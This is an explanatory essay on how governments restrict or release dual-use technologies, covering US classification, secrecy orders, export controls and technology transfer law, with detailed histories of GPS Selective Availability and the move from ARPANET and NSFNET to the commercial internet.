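# How government technologies reach the market, and whether a state could keep advanced AI restricted

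## How does a government keep a technology to itself, and how does it let go?

Governments have built or controlled many technologies that later became ordinary commercial goods, such as satellite navigation, the internet and high-resolution satellite imagery. They have kept others restricted for decades, including the design of nuclear weapons. Whether a technology stays restricted depends partly on law, which gives officials several ways to restrict or release it, and partly on money, rivals and chance. The same question now arises for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which a state might build for itself or take over from a company.

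Most of the disputes concern dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. Brian Weeden, a space-policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, says some American officials try to limit the spread of any technology that might threaten national security, while other agencies and private firms try to widen its use for economic and social benefit. His examples are nuclear power, cryptography and genetic engineering. In each case, the two sides argue about commercial release, the point at which private firms or the public may use, sell or build on the technology.

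### Instruments of restriction

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people with clearance, and declassifies it by lifting that restriction. In the United States, Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information, all of which must hold. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including scientific, technological and economic matters that relate to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. Information is top secret if its disclosure would do "exceptionally grave damage"; the two lower levels are secret and confidential.

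The condition about ownership and control matters most for commercial technology. The order gives officials no power to classify what a firm invents with its own money, outside any government contract, though nuclear secrecy law reaches further. A government contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and pass it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition, and it exempts basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security.

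The official who classifies information must set a date for declassifying it, normally within 10 years and at most 25, though the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from this limit and agencies can obtain other exemptions. In practice, declassification is slower. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, called overclassification a longstanding problem and complained that important records about the attacks of September 11, 2001 were still closed. Those are intelligence records, so the delay shows that the system is slow in general but is little evidence of how long it keeps a technology classified. Reversing a release is harder still, because officials may reclassify something they have declassified and published only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue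 attention.

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose or patent an invention, and it can cover private work that classification cannot. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the procedure. When the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing a private inventor's application might harm national security, the Commissioner shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner must issue the order. If the government already has a property interest in the invention, the opinion of the interested agency's head is enough.

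The order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed every year, and during a war or declared national emergency it stays in force until some months after the conflict or emergency ends. An inventor who publishes anyway may forfeit the invention and any claim against the government. An inventor who complies may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask for compensation. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just.

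Some patent secrecy orders restrict an invention only partly. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types. The first lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and is mainly meant to prevent disclosures that would be unlawful exports. The second puts the technical data under the same handling rules as other classified material. The third is a general order for cases that fit neither of the others.

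Few inventors receive a secrecy order. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a news report on a labour dispute at the patent office, about 50 of the 600,000 applications that arrive each year end under an order. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a nonprofit that has long tracked government secrecy, reported 132 new orders in fiscal year 2017, including 39 "John Doe" orders on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. On either count, the orders affect fewer than one application in 4,000. But they accumulate, because officials rescind few of them. They rescinded only 28 in 2017, and 5,784 were in force at the end of that year. The process also misses inventors who never apply for a patent, since it starts with an application.

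An export control requires a licence before goods, software or knowledge can go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The product may still be sold freely at home. Weeden notes that American controls restrict sales of commercial satellite-navigation receivers with added protection against jamming and false signals, although the methods of protection are well known, and argues that this hinders efforts to deal with such attacks. Of the instruments a government can use, export controls are the most vulnerable to foreign availability, which means that buyers can get an equivalent from another country. Refusing a licence then loses the domestic seller a sale and does little to stop the buyer.

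A state can also restrict a technology by owning the facilities needed to use it. A state that pays for a laboratory, test range or computer network can decide who uses it and for what, and can exclude commercial work even when the underlying methods are published in open journals. This restriction doesn't depend on secrecy, but it becomes mostly ineffective once private firms can afford their own facilities.

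The remaining instrument is to give the public a deliberately degraded version and keep the full one. The best-known example is the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US military once added random error to the public signal while its own users had a better one. A government that does this gets much of the civilian benefit and keeps a military advantage, but it also creates a large group of users who know that something better exists and have good reason to ask for it or work around the defect.

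### The routine route out of US laboratories

Much government technology reaches companies without dispute because the law directs laboratories to offer it. Schacht reported in *Technology Transfer* (2006), a study for Congress, that the federal government was spending about a third of its research and development budget in its own laboratories, which numbered more than 700. Work done for a government mission often has other uses, and over four decades Congress has passed laws to help get that work to firms that could exploit them.

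Congress began to promote technology transfer in 1980 with the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, which made it a federal duty. Congress found that universities and federal laboratories made many of the discoveries while business and labour had to turn them into products, that American innovation might be lagging behind that of other industrial countries, and that no comprehensive national policy existed to help. The U.S. Code requires every federal laboratory to have a technology transfer office, and directors must ensure that transfer work counts in job descriptions and promotions. But the government must strive to transfer technology only "where appropriate", and staff must do so in a way consistent with their laboratory's mission, so a weapons laboratory does not have to offer its weapons.

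The Bayh-Dole Act, also of 1980, deals mainly with research that the government pays others to do. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* lets a nonprofit organisation (including a university) or a small firm keep title to an invention that it makes with federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the reasoning is that owning the patent gives the holder an incentive to develop and sell the result. The funding agency can write a different rule into the contract in some cases, for example when the contractor is under foreign control, when an intelligence authority judges it necessary for its security, or when the work takes place at certain Energy Department facilities devoted to nuclear weapons or naval reactors. A university that holds title can decide who may license the patent, but it can still receive a secrecy order that stops it from publishing the invention.

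The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 allowed government-run laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies, and Congress extended this to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory contributes staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but no money. The partner contributes some of the same things and may also pay. The laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field of use, to any invention that laboratory employees make under the agreement. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes, and in exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, it can require the partner to license the invention to others. Laboratory directors must give preference to businesses in the United States that promise to manufacture substantially there.

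An agreement of this kind can transfer a technology to a company without making it public. The laboratory may protect commercially valuable results from disclosure for up to five years, and since 2021 an agency may extend this to a total of 30 years if the technology needs that long to reach the market. Classified information must stay safeguarded throughout, and the scheme excludes naval reactor facilities. Similarly, an order that Ronald Reagan signed in April 1987 gave the Secretary of Defense six months to list technologies that might be useful to American industry and universities, but let the head of any agency hold back a technology whose transfer would harm national security. None of these laws declassifies anything, but they create a route to market for technology that the state does not want to keep.

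### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Popular accounts tend to describe any military technology in civilian hands as something that got away. That description covers at least four different histories.

In cases of planned civilian access, the state intended all along for outsiders to have the technology. GPS began this way. Weeden traces the instruction to consider civilian users to a 1973 Pentagon memo, written long before any GPS satellite was in service. Such cases cannot count as failures of containment, because nothing was contained.

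In a policy reversal under pressure, the state lifts a restriction on a technology that it could have maintained for at least a while, because it decides that the restriction's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The restriction may have been working well until then.

Independent development means that outsiders reach the same result without access to the secret. The government can keep its own files classified for decades afterwards, but that secrecy does almost nothing to restrict the technology.

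A leak is the unauthorized release of restricted information by an insider or an intruder. It does not end the legal restriction. Under Obama's order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so officials may have to treat a document as secret even when anyone else can read it online.

These histories support different conclusions about what a state can keep to itself. A leak or an independent discovery is evidence that control was difficult, while a policy reversal is evidence about the drawbacks of keeping control. A technology can also be released in more than one of these ways. The US government designed GPS with a civilian signal and later, after years of argument, stopped deliberately making that signal less accurate.

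### Pressures for release

Seven pressures recur in disputes over restricted technologies.

- Budgets: a system can cost money for decades, and a government short of funds looks for paying customers or private owners to carry part of the bill.
- Lobbying: firms that expect to profit from release, often with civilian agencies on their side, press legislators and officials to loosen the rules.
- Foreign availability: when another country sells an equivalent, domestic firms can argue that the restriction hurts them and protects nobody.
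- Independent development: outsiders who find the result for themselves can usually publish or sell it, which leaves the state guarding something its rivals can already obtain.
- Litigation: a company or researcher asks a court to find that a restriction exceeds the government's powers or violates a constitutional right, and officials may give way early to avoid a ruling.
- Leaks: once the secret is in circulation, continued restriction mainly burdens the people who obey it.
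- The state's own need for outside users: a government may want private buyers to bring down its costs, private engineers to improve the technology, or foreign users to adopt it as a standard.

Independent development and leaks are both pressures and outcomes, because either can end a restriction or persuade officials that it will soon end. Several pressures usually act together, so it is hard to say which was decisive, but timing helps. For example, a rival product that appeared two years after a rule changed cannot have caused the change by being on the market, though officials' expectation of it may have.

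Comparing technologies therefore means asking the same five questions about each. Did the state restrict the knowledge, the device, its full performance, or only its sale abroad? Who outside the state wanted it, and how much influence did they have? What changed shortly before the restriction ended? How long did the restriction last, counted from when outsiders could first have used the technology? What did the state still keep to itself afterward? Popular histories often omit this last question. GPS, for example, is free to anyone with a receiver, but its satellites still broadcast encrypted signals that only users with the codes can read.

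## Why did GPS become a free service for everyone?

The Pentagon planned GPS for civilians as well as soldiers, but it tried to reserve the system's full accuracy for itself. It began to degrade the public signal in 1990 and stopped in 2000, after civilian engineers had learned to cancel the error and other countries had begun to offer or plan rival systems. TRANSIT, an older navigation system, comes closer to the popular idea of a closed military technology that civilians later obtained.

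### TRANSIT, the Navy's earlier system

The US Navy built the TRANSIT satellite system in the early 1960s so that submarines carrying nuclear missiles could check their positions before a launch. The idea came from Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory found they could work out its orbit from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal as it passed overhead. They then realised that someone who knew a satellite's orbit could reverse the calculation to find their own position. TRANSIT was accurate to within about 200 metres, but it was too slow for aircraft, and a ship could wait hours for the next satellite.

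McLaughlin (1997), in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, writes that TRANSIT's designers coded its signals to keep out unauthorised users and that civilian pressure led the government to release the codes in 1967. There is good evidence for the release. Kennedy and Crawford (1998), in a history from the laboratory that built TRANSIT, report that the vice president opened the system to commercial and private users in July 1967 and allowed companies to make and sell receivers. The evidence for civilian pressure is weaker, because McLaughlin's source, a study for the White House by Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) called *The Global Positioning System*, records only that civilians gained access in 1967.

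Civilian users of TRANSIT soon outnumbered the Navy's. By 1983 only 800 of its nearly 39,000 users were military. Kennedy and Crawford put the eventual total at more than 80,000 receivers, which people used for navigation, surveying and settling the boundaries of oil and mineral claims.

### The 1983 announcement and what came before it

GPS began in April 1973, when the deputy secretary of defense, William Clements, merged competing Navy and Air Force projects. Clements also wrote the memo that told the designers to consider civilian users. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its position in three dimensions and correct its own clock.

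The designers of GPS gave its satellites two codes, a coarse one that anyone could use and a precise one that the military could encrypt. McLaughlin quotes Daniel Malone, a retired Army colonel who thought the GPS designers were smarter than TRANSIT's for this reason. McLaughlin takes the two codes as evidence that the Pentagon always meant to let civilians use GPS, but on its own terms.

According to many histories, however, including the account by Pace and colleagues, President Reagan opened GPS to civilians in September 1983. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational, which officials then expected in 1988.

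Earlier records contradict the accounts that credit the 1983 statement with opening GPS to civilians. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that GPS could replace many civilian navigation systems at a large saving. Congress then ordered the executive branch to plan for fewer, shared systems. In April 1981, more than two years before the airliner was shot down, the Defense Department published a notice promising civilian and commercial users worldwide access to the coarse code at the best accuracy national security allowed. It expected this to be 200 metres at first and said it would review the figure every year. Weeden reports that there is no known directive behind the 1983 statement, and that former officials could not recall any change in GPS policy that resulted from it.

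Reagan's statement still made an obscure military programme famous and allowed the United States to contrast its openness with Soviet conduct. It probably also sped up existing plans for airliners to use GPS. Several former officials told Weeden that supporters of civilian use repeatedly cited the statement in later disputes between departments. Although Reagan did not create civilian access, later administrations would have found it embarrassing to withdraw his public commitment to it.

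### The cost of receivers

The Pentagon had a financial reason to want GPS used widely. In the early 1970s the defence budget was under pressure, and supporters of the programme had to show that it would save money. McLaughlin reports that in 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, counted more than 200 models of navigation receiver in the military's inventory and estimated that GPS could save over $400 million a year by replacing older systems.

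Even so, if costs were at the low end of the range and the military made every possible saving, the full system of 24 satellites would take about 25 years to pay for itself. If costs were at the high end, it would never pay for itself, because GPS would cost more to run than the military saved on running the older systems.

Receivers made up much of the cost. The Pentagon planned to buy about 23,000 of them, at an average price the Institute estimated at $25,000. The Institute thought that microelectronics could cut the price to about $7,000, but only if the Pentagon bought nearly 100,000, because the new technology's high fixed costs had to be spread over many units. By these estimates, total spending on receivers would rise by about a fifth, from $575 million to $700 million, and the military would get more than four times as many.

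The Institute proposed to get the extra users by giving receivers to the army's ground forces. Its study, the main cost study of the time, did not count civilian sales, which could spread the same fixed costs without more military spending. This weakens McLaughlin's claim that the Pentagon had planned from the start for civilian demand to make GPS affordable, although officials had certainly planned for civilian access.

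That market did eventually help lower the military's costs. In 1993 the Pentagon bought 13,999 lightweight receivers for $21.9 million, or about $1,565 each, less than a quarter of the Institute's optimistic price even before adjusting for inflation. McLaughlin attributes a large part of the saving to civilian sales. Pace and colleagues, citing an industry group, add that the manufacturer benefited from companies' research for civilian products.

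But prices had begun to fall before there were many civilian buyers. By 1985 the military was paying up to 62 percent less for receivers than its 1979 targets. The first civilian model had only just appeared, and it cost $150,000 and took two people to carry. Annual civilian sales were still only $85 million in 1990. Cheaper electronics must explain much of the early drop in prices, with civilian demand becoming more important in the 1990s.

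Civilian sales also came too late to rescue the programme when it was most at risk. In 1979 the defense secretary's office cut about $500 million, or 30 percent, from the programme's budget for the next several years, and planners reduced the constellation from 24 satellites to 18. No military service wanted to pay for a system that all of them would use. According to Pace and colleagues, the programme's funding was cut to zero in 1980 through 1982, and the defense secretary's office had to restore it.

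### Selective Availability and how users removed it

The designers expected the coarse code to give civilians an accuracy of about 100 metres. In tests it gave 20 to 30 metres, which was close to what the military signal provided. The Pentagon feared that hostile forces would use the civilian signal to guide weapons, so it added a deliberate error called Selective Availability. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times and false information about their orbits. From March 25, 1990, civilian users could count on a position accurate to within 100 metres only 95 percent of the time. Military receivers had keys that removed the error.

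The public GPS signal was a degraded version, much like the weakened encryption that the government let companies export and the commercial satellite images whose detail it limited. Critics suggested that the Pentagon provide the accurate signal in peacetime and degrade it only in a crisis. The Pentagon replied that civilians would come to depend on the accuracy, and that a president would find it extremely difficult to take away.

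Civilian users already had a way around the error. Differential GPS uses a reference station, which is a receiver at a precisely surveyed position. The station calculates from that position how far away each satellite should be, compares this with the distance it measures, and broadcasts the difference to nearby receivers.

Suppose a coastal station calculates that a satellite is 22,000,000 metres away. The satellite's clock is deliberately wrong, so the signal seems to take 267 billionths of a second too long, and the station measures 22,000,080 metres. It broadcasts a correction of minus 80 metres for that satellite. A ship 50 kilometres away measures its own distance to the same satellite as 22,030,083 metres, subtracts 80, and gets 22,030,003. If the true distance is 22,030,000 metres, the ship has reduced its error from 83 metres to 3. The remaining error comes from its own receiver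 and signals that bounce off nearby surfaces. The ship corrects its distances to at least three other satellites in the same way, then calculates its position.

The station needs no secret key. Receivers in the same area have almost the same error, so anyone who can measure it in one place can correct it for everyone nearby. Pace and colleagues give a typical accuracy of 1 to 5 metres when the station is within 100 to 200 kilometres. An undegraded civilian signal would have given 20 to 30 metres, so many people who worked around the restriction got more accurate positions than they would have had without it.

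Surveyors were already using differential methods in the 1980s, when few GPS satellites were in orbit and Selective Availability had not begun. Its deliberate error gave many more people a reason to pay for corrections. One American company, John E. Chance and Associates, used satellites to send subscribers corrections from ten reference stations, and claimed an accuracy of about 40 centimetres. An industry source told *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1991 that the Pentagon should either have made the public signal too poor to become popular or have offered 25-metre accuracy and saved the error for wartime. The source said the Pentagon's middle course had encouraged people to invest early in countermeasures.

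Other parts of the federal government also invested in correcting GPS errors. A ship entering a harbour needs to know its position to within 8 to 20 metres, so the Coast Guard built a network of reference stations around American ports and declared it operational in January 1996. The Federal Aviation Administration planned the Wide Area Augmentation System, which would broadcast corrections across the country from satellites so that airliners could use GPS when approaching an airport. The Transportation Department, which then oversaw both agencies, was therefore funding work to remove an error that the Defense Department was paying to create. Weeden notes that defence officials saw the aviation system as a threat to national security.

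McLaughlin sees some sense in the arrangement because free government corrections would discourage private companies from setting up their own services, and officials could switch off government stations more easily than private ones in a crisis. This argument holds only for American territory, since the United States had no comparable control over a reference station that another country or its army chose to build.

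### Switching off the error in wartime

The Pentagon also had to remove the error for its own troops. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American forces had far too few military receivers, so the Pentagon hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial ones. According to Pace and colleagues, close to 90 percent of the GPS receivers in the war were commercial models. These lacked the keys needed to correct the error, so Selective Availability would have misled American soldiers in a desert with few roads or landmarks. The government therefore set the error to zero, in August 1990 according to Pace and colleagues, or in September according to the government's own *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. Both sources say it restored the error on July 1, 1991. It removed the error again for the same reason during the 1994 operation in Haiti.

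The error was meant as a safeguard against wartime enemies, but it was off during the only large war in which it might have been useful. McLaughlin points out that American officials believed neither opponent could use GPS, so the error might still have worked against a more capable enemy. But both cases show that the Pentagon could not apply it while its own forces depended on civilian equipment, so it replaced the commercial receivers and signed a contract for up to 94,000 military ones.

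### The decisions of 1996 and 2000

Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council to study the future of GPS. In their joint report, *The Global Positioning System* (1995), they recommended setting the deliberate error in civilian signals to zero immediately and abandoning the practice after three years. The panel, chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, gave the military's advantage the highest priority.

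The disagreement was mainly about how capable an enemy would be. Defence officials told the Council's committee that adversaries were much more likely to use the ordinary public signal than to set up differential GPS, and that American forces could find and jam or destroy local reference stations. The committee answered that anyone sophisticated enough to build GPS-guided weapons could also run a reference station and make it hard to detect. It recommended that the military learn to jam satellite navigation in a war zone instead of degrading it everywhere.

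Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud only 20 to 25 percent more accurate, and that Selective Availability made little difference to this. They worried more about cruise missiles, which drift off course over long flights unless something corrects them. But a cruise missile could also use differential corrections, so the deliberate error introduced by Selective Availability offered only limited protection against these missiles.

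Russia's GLONASS satellites strengthened the case for ending Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal. GLONASS broadcast a civilian signal with no deliberate error, about as accurate as the GPS one would have been without it. One American manufacturer, Magnavox, built receivers that could use both systems. McLaughlin considers GLONASS a weak second choice for most buyers because its signals were less reliable, so it probably took few customers from GPS. But an enemy could still use it to get much of the accuracy that the United States was withholding.

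American manufacturers had meanwhile formed a lobby, the US GPS Industry Council, to fight export controls because they feared that foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions. In 1991 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export civilian receivers without individual licences, while keeping strict controls on military ones. By the mid-1990s, exports made up 45 to 50 percent of the manufacturers' sales. These companies now needed foreign governments and businesses to trust a system that the US military owned and could degrade at will.

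The Clinton administration spent nearly a year negotiating a policy among the departments and announced it on March 29, 1996. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) committed the government to provide the civilian signal worldwide "free of direct user fees". The government also intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, and the president would review the matter every year from 2000. In the meantime, the Defense Department had to develop other ways to prevent hostile use without unduly disrupting civilians. The trade publication FlightGlobal quoted the Industry Council as saying, "International customers can now make confident investment decisions."

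The government stopped adding error to civilian GPS signals much sooner than the deadline, after a little over nine years in total. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced on May 1 that the error would stop at midnight and that civilians could then locate themselves up to ten times more accurately. Existing receivers improved at once, without modification. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the number of users at more than 4 million and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, so a later president could not simply turn the error back on.

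### Galileo and the failure of user fees

Weeden says that the early date surprised many people, including some in the government, and links it to foreign competition. European governments had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s, but the United States had blocked both an international system and European participation in GPS. In 1999 the European Union started its own programme, Galileo. Clinton acted the following year, which fits Weeden's explanation but doesn't prove that competition from Galileo determined the date, because differential GPS had already removed most of the military benefit that the Pentagon would lose.

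Some American officials had another reason to make GPS as good and as cheap as possible. If everyone adopted it, other countries would have less reason to build their own systems, and the world would depend on one that the US military controlled. This failed in Europe, where American attempts to discourage Galileo, Europe's own system, increased support for it, particularly as the European Union became more involved in security.

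The United States and Europe then argued about frequencies. The US military was developing a new encrypted signal, M-code, that would let it jam civilian signals in one area while still using its own. European planners proposed that Galileo's protected signal overlap M-code's frequencies, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, asked European defence ministers to intervene, but they did not control the Galileo programme. An agreement in 2004 moved Galileo's signal so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code, and made the two systems' civilian signals work together. Later that year, the Bush administration accepted in its GPS policy that GPS would have to compete with other systems for users.

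Competition also helped keep GPS free. Congress ordered a study of user fees in 1984, and some defence officials, who saw civilians as free riders, raised the idea of fees again under Bush. Weeden attributes the idea's failure largely to the fear that fees would discourage use and give other countries a reason to build alternatives.

Fees were also hard to collect. A GPS receiver sends nothing back, so the operator cannot tell who is using the signal or how often. The National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council noted that a private owner would have to encrypt the civilian signal to charge for it, which would make hundreds of thousands of existing receivers useless. The government could tax receivers in the United States, but not those bought and used abroad. Serving an extra user costs nothing, and the growing industry was already bringing in ordinary tax revenue.

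Geostar, a private company that operated from 1983 to 1991, tried a positioning system that it could charge for. The system used two-way communication and calculated each customer's position at a central site, so Geostar knew whom it was serving. After equipment failures and launch delays, the company could not raise the $100 million to $200 million it needed to complete its satellites. By then, commercial GPS receivers were available at competitive prices, and their owners paid nothing for the signal.

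### What the military kept and what it gained

The military still controls GPS, even though civilians can use it for free. It operates the satellites and reserves the encrypted signals for its own forces, allies and other approved users. It can also jam civilian signals within a war zone, which it had to prepare for under the 1996 policy. Regional jamming can leave most of the world unaffected, whereas the global error affected every civilian user to hinder a few enemies. The military also uses the satellites to detect nuclear explosions.

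McLaughlin argues that the Defense Department gained more than anyone from civilian access. His best evidence is that receivers became cheaper. The military originally planned to equip mainly ships and aircraft, with a small number of receivers for ground forces, but by 1995 it had bought more than 75,000 and could give them to ordinary infantry units. Civilian factories also supplied receivers quickly in 1990, when military production could not. McLaughlin goes too far in saying that GPS would probably have been impossible without civilian demand, because the programme survived its worst budget crises before that demand existed. But his more modest claim that civilian buyers made GPS much more useful to the military is convincing.

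McLaughlin was too optimistic about interference. GPS signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. At a conference in 1994, a Magnavox manager showed two homemade jammers, each not much bigger than a cigarette packet, and claimed that they could block every civilian receiver within 10 miles. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position or time. McLaughlin thought it extremely difficult even against civilian receivers and hoped that hostile forces could not manage it. By 2024, according to a group of flight operations specialists, spoofing affected more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

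Weeden argues that the policies that opened GPS unintentionally made civilian signals more vulnerable to attack. To make their civilian signals work together, countries put them on the same or similar frequencies, where an attacker can jam them all at once. Military signals are separate, so a government can jam the civilian ones without disrupting its own forces. The Pentagon also had little incentive to protect the civilian GPS signal from attack, since it wanted to be able to deny that signal to enemies.

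Some jamming would have happened even if only the American military had used GPS, because an enemy would have had good reason to jam it and its weak signals are easy to jam. But airliners would not have been relying on it. A 2019 study sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GPS had brought the American economy more than $1.4 trillion in benefits, though it described the figure as rough. Civilians are also heavily exposed to interference, and they have much less protection from it than the military does.

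## How did a defence research network become the commercial internet?

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened in 1969. Its methods were never secret. The government paid for the lines and switching computers, so it controlled the network, and it used this control to limit who could connect and for what purpose. By 1989 officials planned for companies to take over, and traffic then grew so fast that they could not delay the change for long. They loosened the limits in stages and closed the main publicly funded network in 1995.

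### An open technique on a closed network

ARPANET used packet switching, in which a computer cuts a message into small addressed blocks, or packets, and switches pass them along shared lines to their destination. A telephone call, by contrast, held a circuit open for as long as it lasted. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, published a packet-switching design in 1964, and Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently developed the same idea. ARPANET's engineers described their work at open conferences. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published in an engineering journal the principles behind TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange packets.

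*Toward a Public Metanetwork* (Kahin and McConnell, 1992) describes ARPANET as an experiment to show what computer networks could do and to let researchers share machines. The popular story that the Pentagon built it to survive a nuclear attack appears even in *NSFNET*, the final report of the university consortium that ran ARPANET's main successor. But surviving an attack was the aim of Paul Baran's work at RAND.

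Universities generally needed a DARPA contract to connect to the network. Stanford and MIT had such contracts, and many companies that worked for the government connected too. By one estimate, only about half of the large American research universities ever had a connection.

ARPA tried early on to give ARPANET away, because its job was to fund research and running a daily service for hundreds of users was a distraction. In the early 1970s Lawrence Roberts, who headed ARPA's computing office, offered the network to AT&T, which then dominated American telephony. AT&T declined because its engineers thought packet switching did not fit the telephone system. The Pentagon kept ARPANET largely because AT&T declined, and ARPA handed it to the Defense Communications Agency in 1975. That year Telenet, a company that ARPANET's main contractor had founded, opened a packet-switched service to paying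 customers, with Roberts as its president. Packet switching therefore reached the market 20 years before the government closed its own backbone.

### From the Pentagon to the National Science Foundation

By 1983 ARPANET was congested, and the Defense Department moved military traffic to a separate network, MILNET, which had its own rules of entry. This made it much easier for civilian officials to admit more outsiders to the research network later, because the armed forces lost little when they did.

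Computer scientists at universities without DARPA contracts had meanwhile complained of being shut out. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, paid for a network called CSNET to serve them. It linked 40 sites by 1983 and 200 in 12 countries by 1988. Some of these sites belonged to companies whose traffic related to federal research.

In 1985 the Defense Department passed responsibility for civilian research networking to the National Science Foundation, which first tried to extend ARPANET. The foundation gave DARPA $4 million to connect 40 more colleges, but the defence bureaucracy took until 1990 to finish. By then DARPA was dismantling ARPANET, and technicians installed and removed some of the new equipment in the same week.

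The foundation's own network, NSFNET, began in 1986 as a link between five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research laboratory. Campus networks connected to regional networks, and its long-distance backbone joined the regions. The foundation controlled the backbone and let the regional networks use it for free. Those networks could set their own rules for traffic that stayed off the backbone.

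### Traffic grew faster than the budget

The first backbone carried 56,000 bits per second, and users had overloaded it by mid-1987. The foundation then held a competition for a faster one. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, won in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI. In July 1988 they opened a backbone that ran at 1.5 million bits per second, and traffic doubled within a month. By late 1991 they had installed equipment for 45 million bits per second, 800 times the speed of the first backbone.

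Rapid growth in traffic left officials with few ways to economise. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990) reports that Stephen Wolff, who directed networking at the National Science Foundation, suggested barring email from the backbone so that private companies would carry it. This would have cut traffic by about 30 percent, but growth would have made up the difference in two months.

*Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the fullest account of the network's growth and the disputes over it. Wolff, one of the witnesses, said monthly traffic had risen from 200 million packets in August 1988 to 11 billion. The National Science Foundation's cost had only doubled, from $14 million to $28 million over five years, because faster lines carry each packet more cheaply. By the time the backbone closed, the foundation had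 spent $57.9 million on it.

These sums are small for a national network because others paid most of the cost. In 1990 the foundation paid less than $3 million of the backbone's roughly $10 million annual cost. The state of Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and MCI covered the rest with equipment, circuits and staff. Both companies hoped to learn how to run a service they could later sell. Each upgrade therefore made the foundation more dependent on partners who would eventually want paying customers.

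### The acceptable use policy

The foundation limited what people could send over the backbone. *Pricing the Internet* (Perlman, 1995) gives two reasons: the law required the foundation to support computing "primarily for research and education in the sciences and engineering", and officials did not want a subsidised network to compete with commercial ones.

The first acceptable use policy, a draft in force from 1988, required all traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 an interim version changed the purpose to "research and education in and among academic institutions". The February 1992 version changed this to "open research and education" and extended it to companies' research arms if they were doing open scholarly work. The text that NSF (1992) posted that June allowed firms to announce new products for research or teaching, but not to advertise.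 It ruled out other for-profit activity and "extensive use for private or personal business".

Curran (2015) recalls in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that the seemingly slight 1990 change to the acceptable use policy was enough for providers to stop asking new customers what research they intended to do. Curran was writing 25 years later and at first dated the change to 1991, so this recollection is better evidence of how providers treated the rule than of what the National Science Foundation meant by it.

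Wolff had interpreted the policy generously from the start. According to the history *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, he let MCI's commercial mail service connect to the backbone, and later CompuServe's, on the grounds that researchers could then write to more of the people they needed to reach. The policy applied to the purpose of a message, not its sender, and Perlman notes that the foundation had no practical way to tell commercial traffic from the rest. People could conduct business by email without much risk because nobody read it. But Wolff told Congress that the foundation's lawyers considered the 1992 text the most liberal reading the law allowed.

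At a Harvard workshop in March 1990, Wolff distinguished commercialization from privatization, which people often confused. Commercialization meant letting companies use the network and sell services over it, while privatization meant ending the federal role in providing or subsidizing it. A government can commercialize a network and still fund it indefinitely. Wolff wanted both changes, and thought the foundation could privatize the network by giving its subsidy to universities, which would then buy service from competing companies. Kahin warned that some regional networks might need commercial customers before they could survive without federal money.

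### A private internet beside the public one

A company that wanted the internet for ordinary business could not send that traffic over the government's free backbone, so other companies could charge to carry it. UUNET sold connections under the name AlterNet. In 1989 William Schrader and Martin Schoffstall, who had helped run New York's regional network, borrowed against their houses to found Performance Systems International (PSI). Both providers built national networks on leased telephone lines. They could use the government's backbone to carry research traffic between their customers and universities, but not to connect one paying customer to another.

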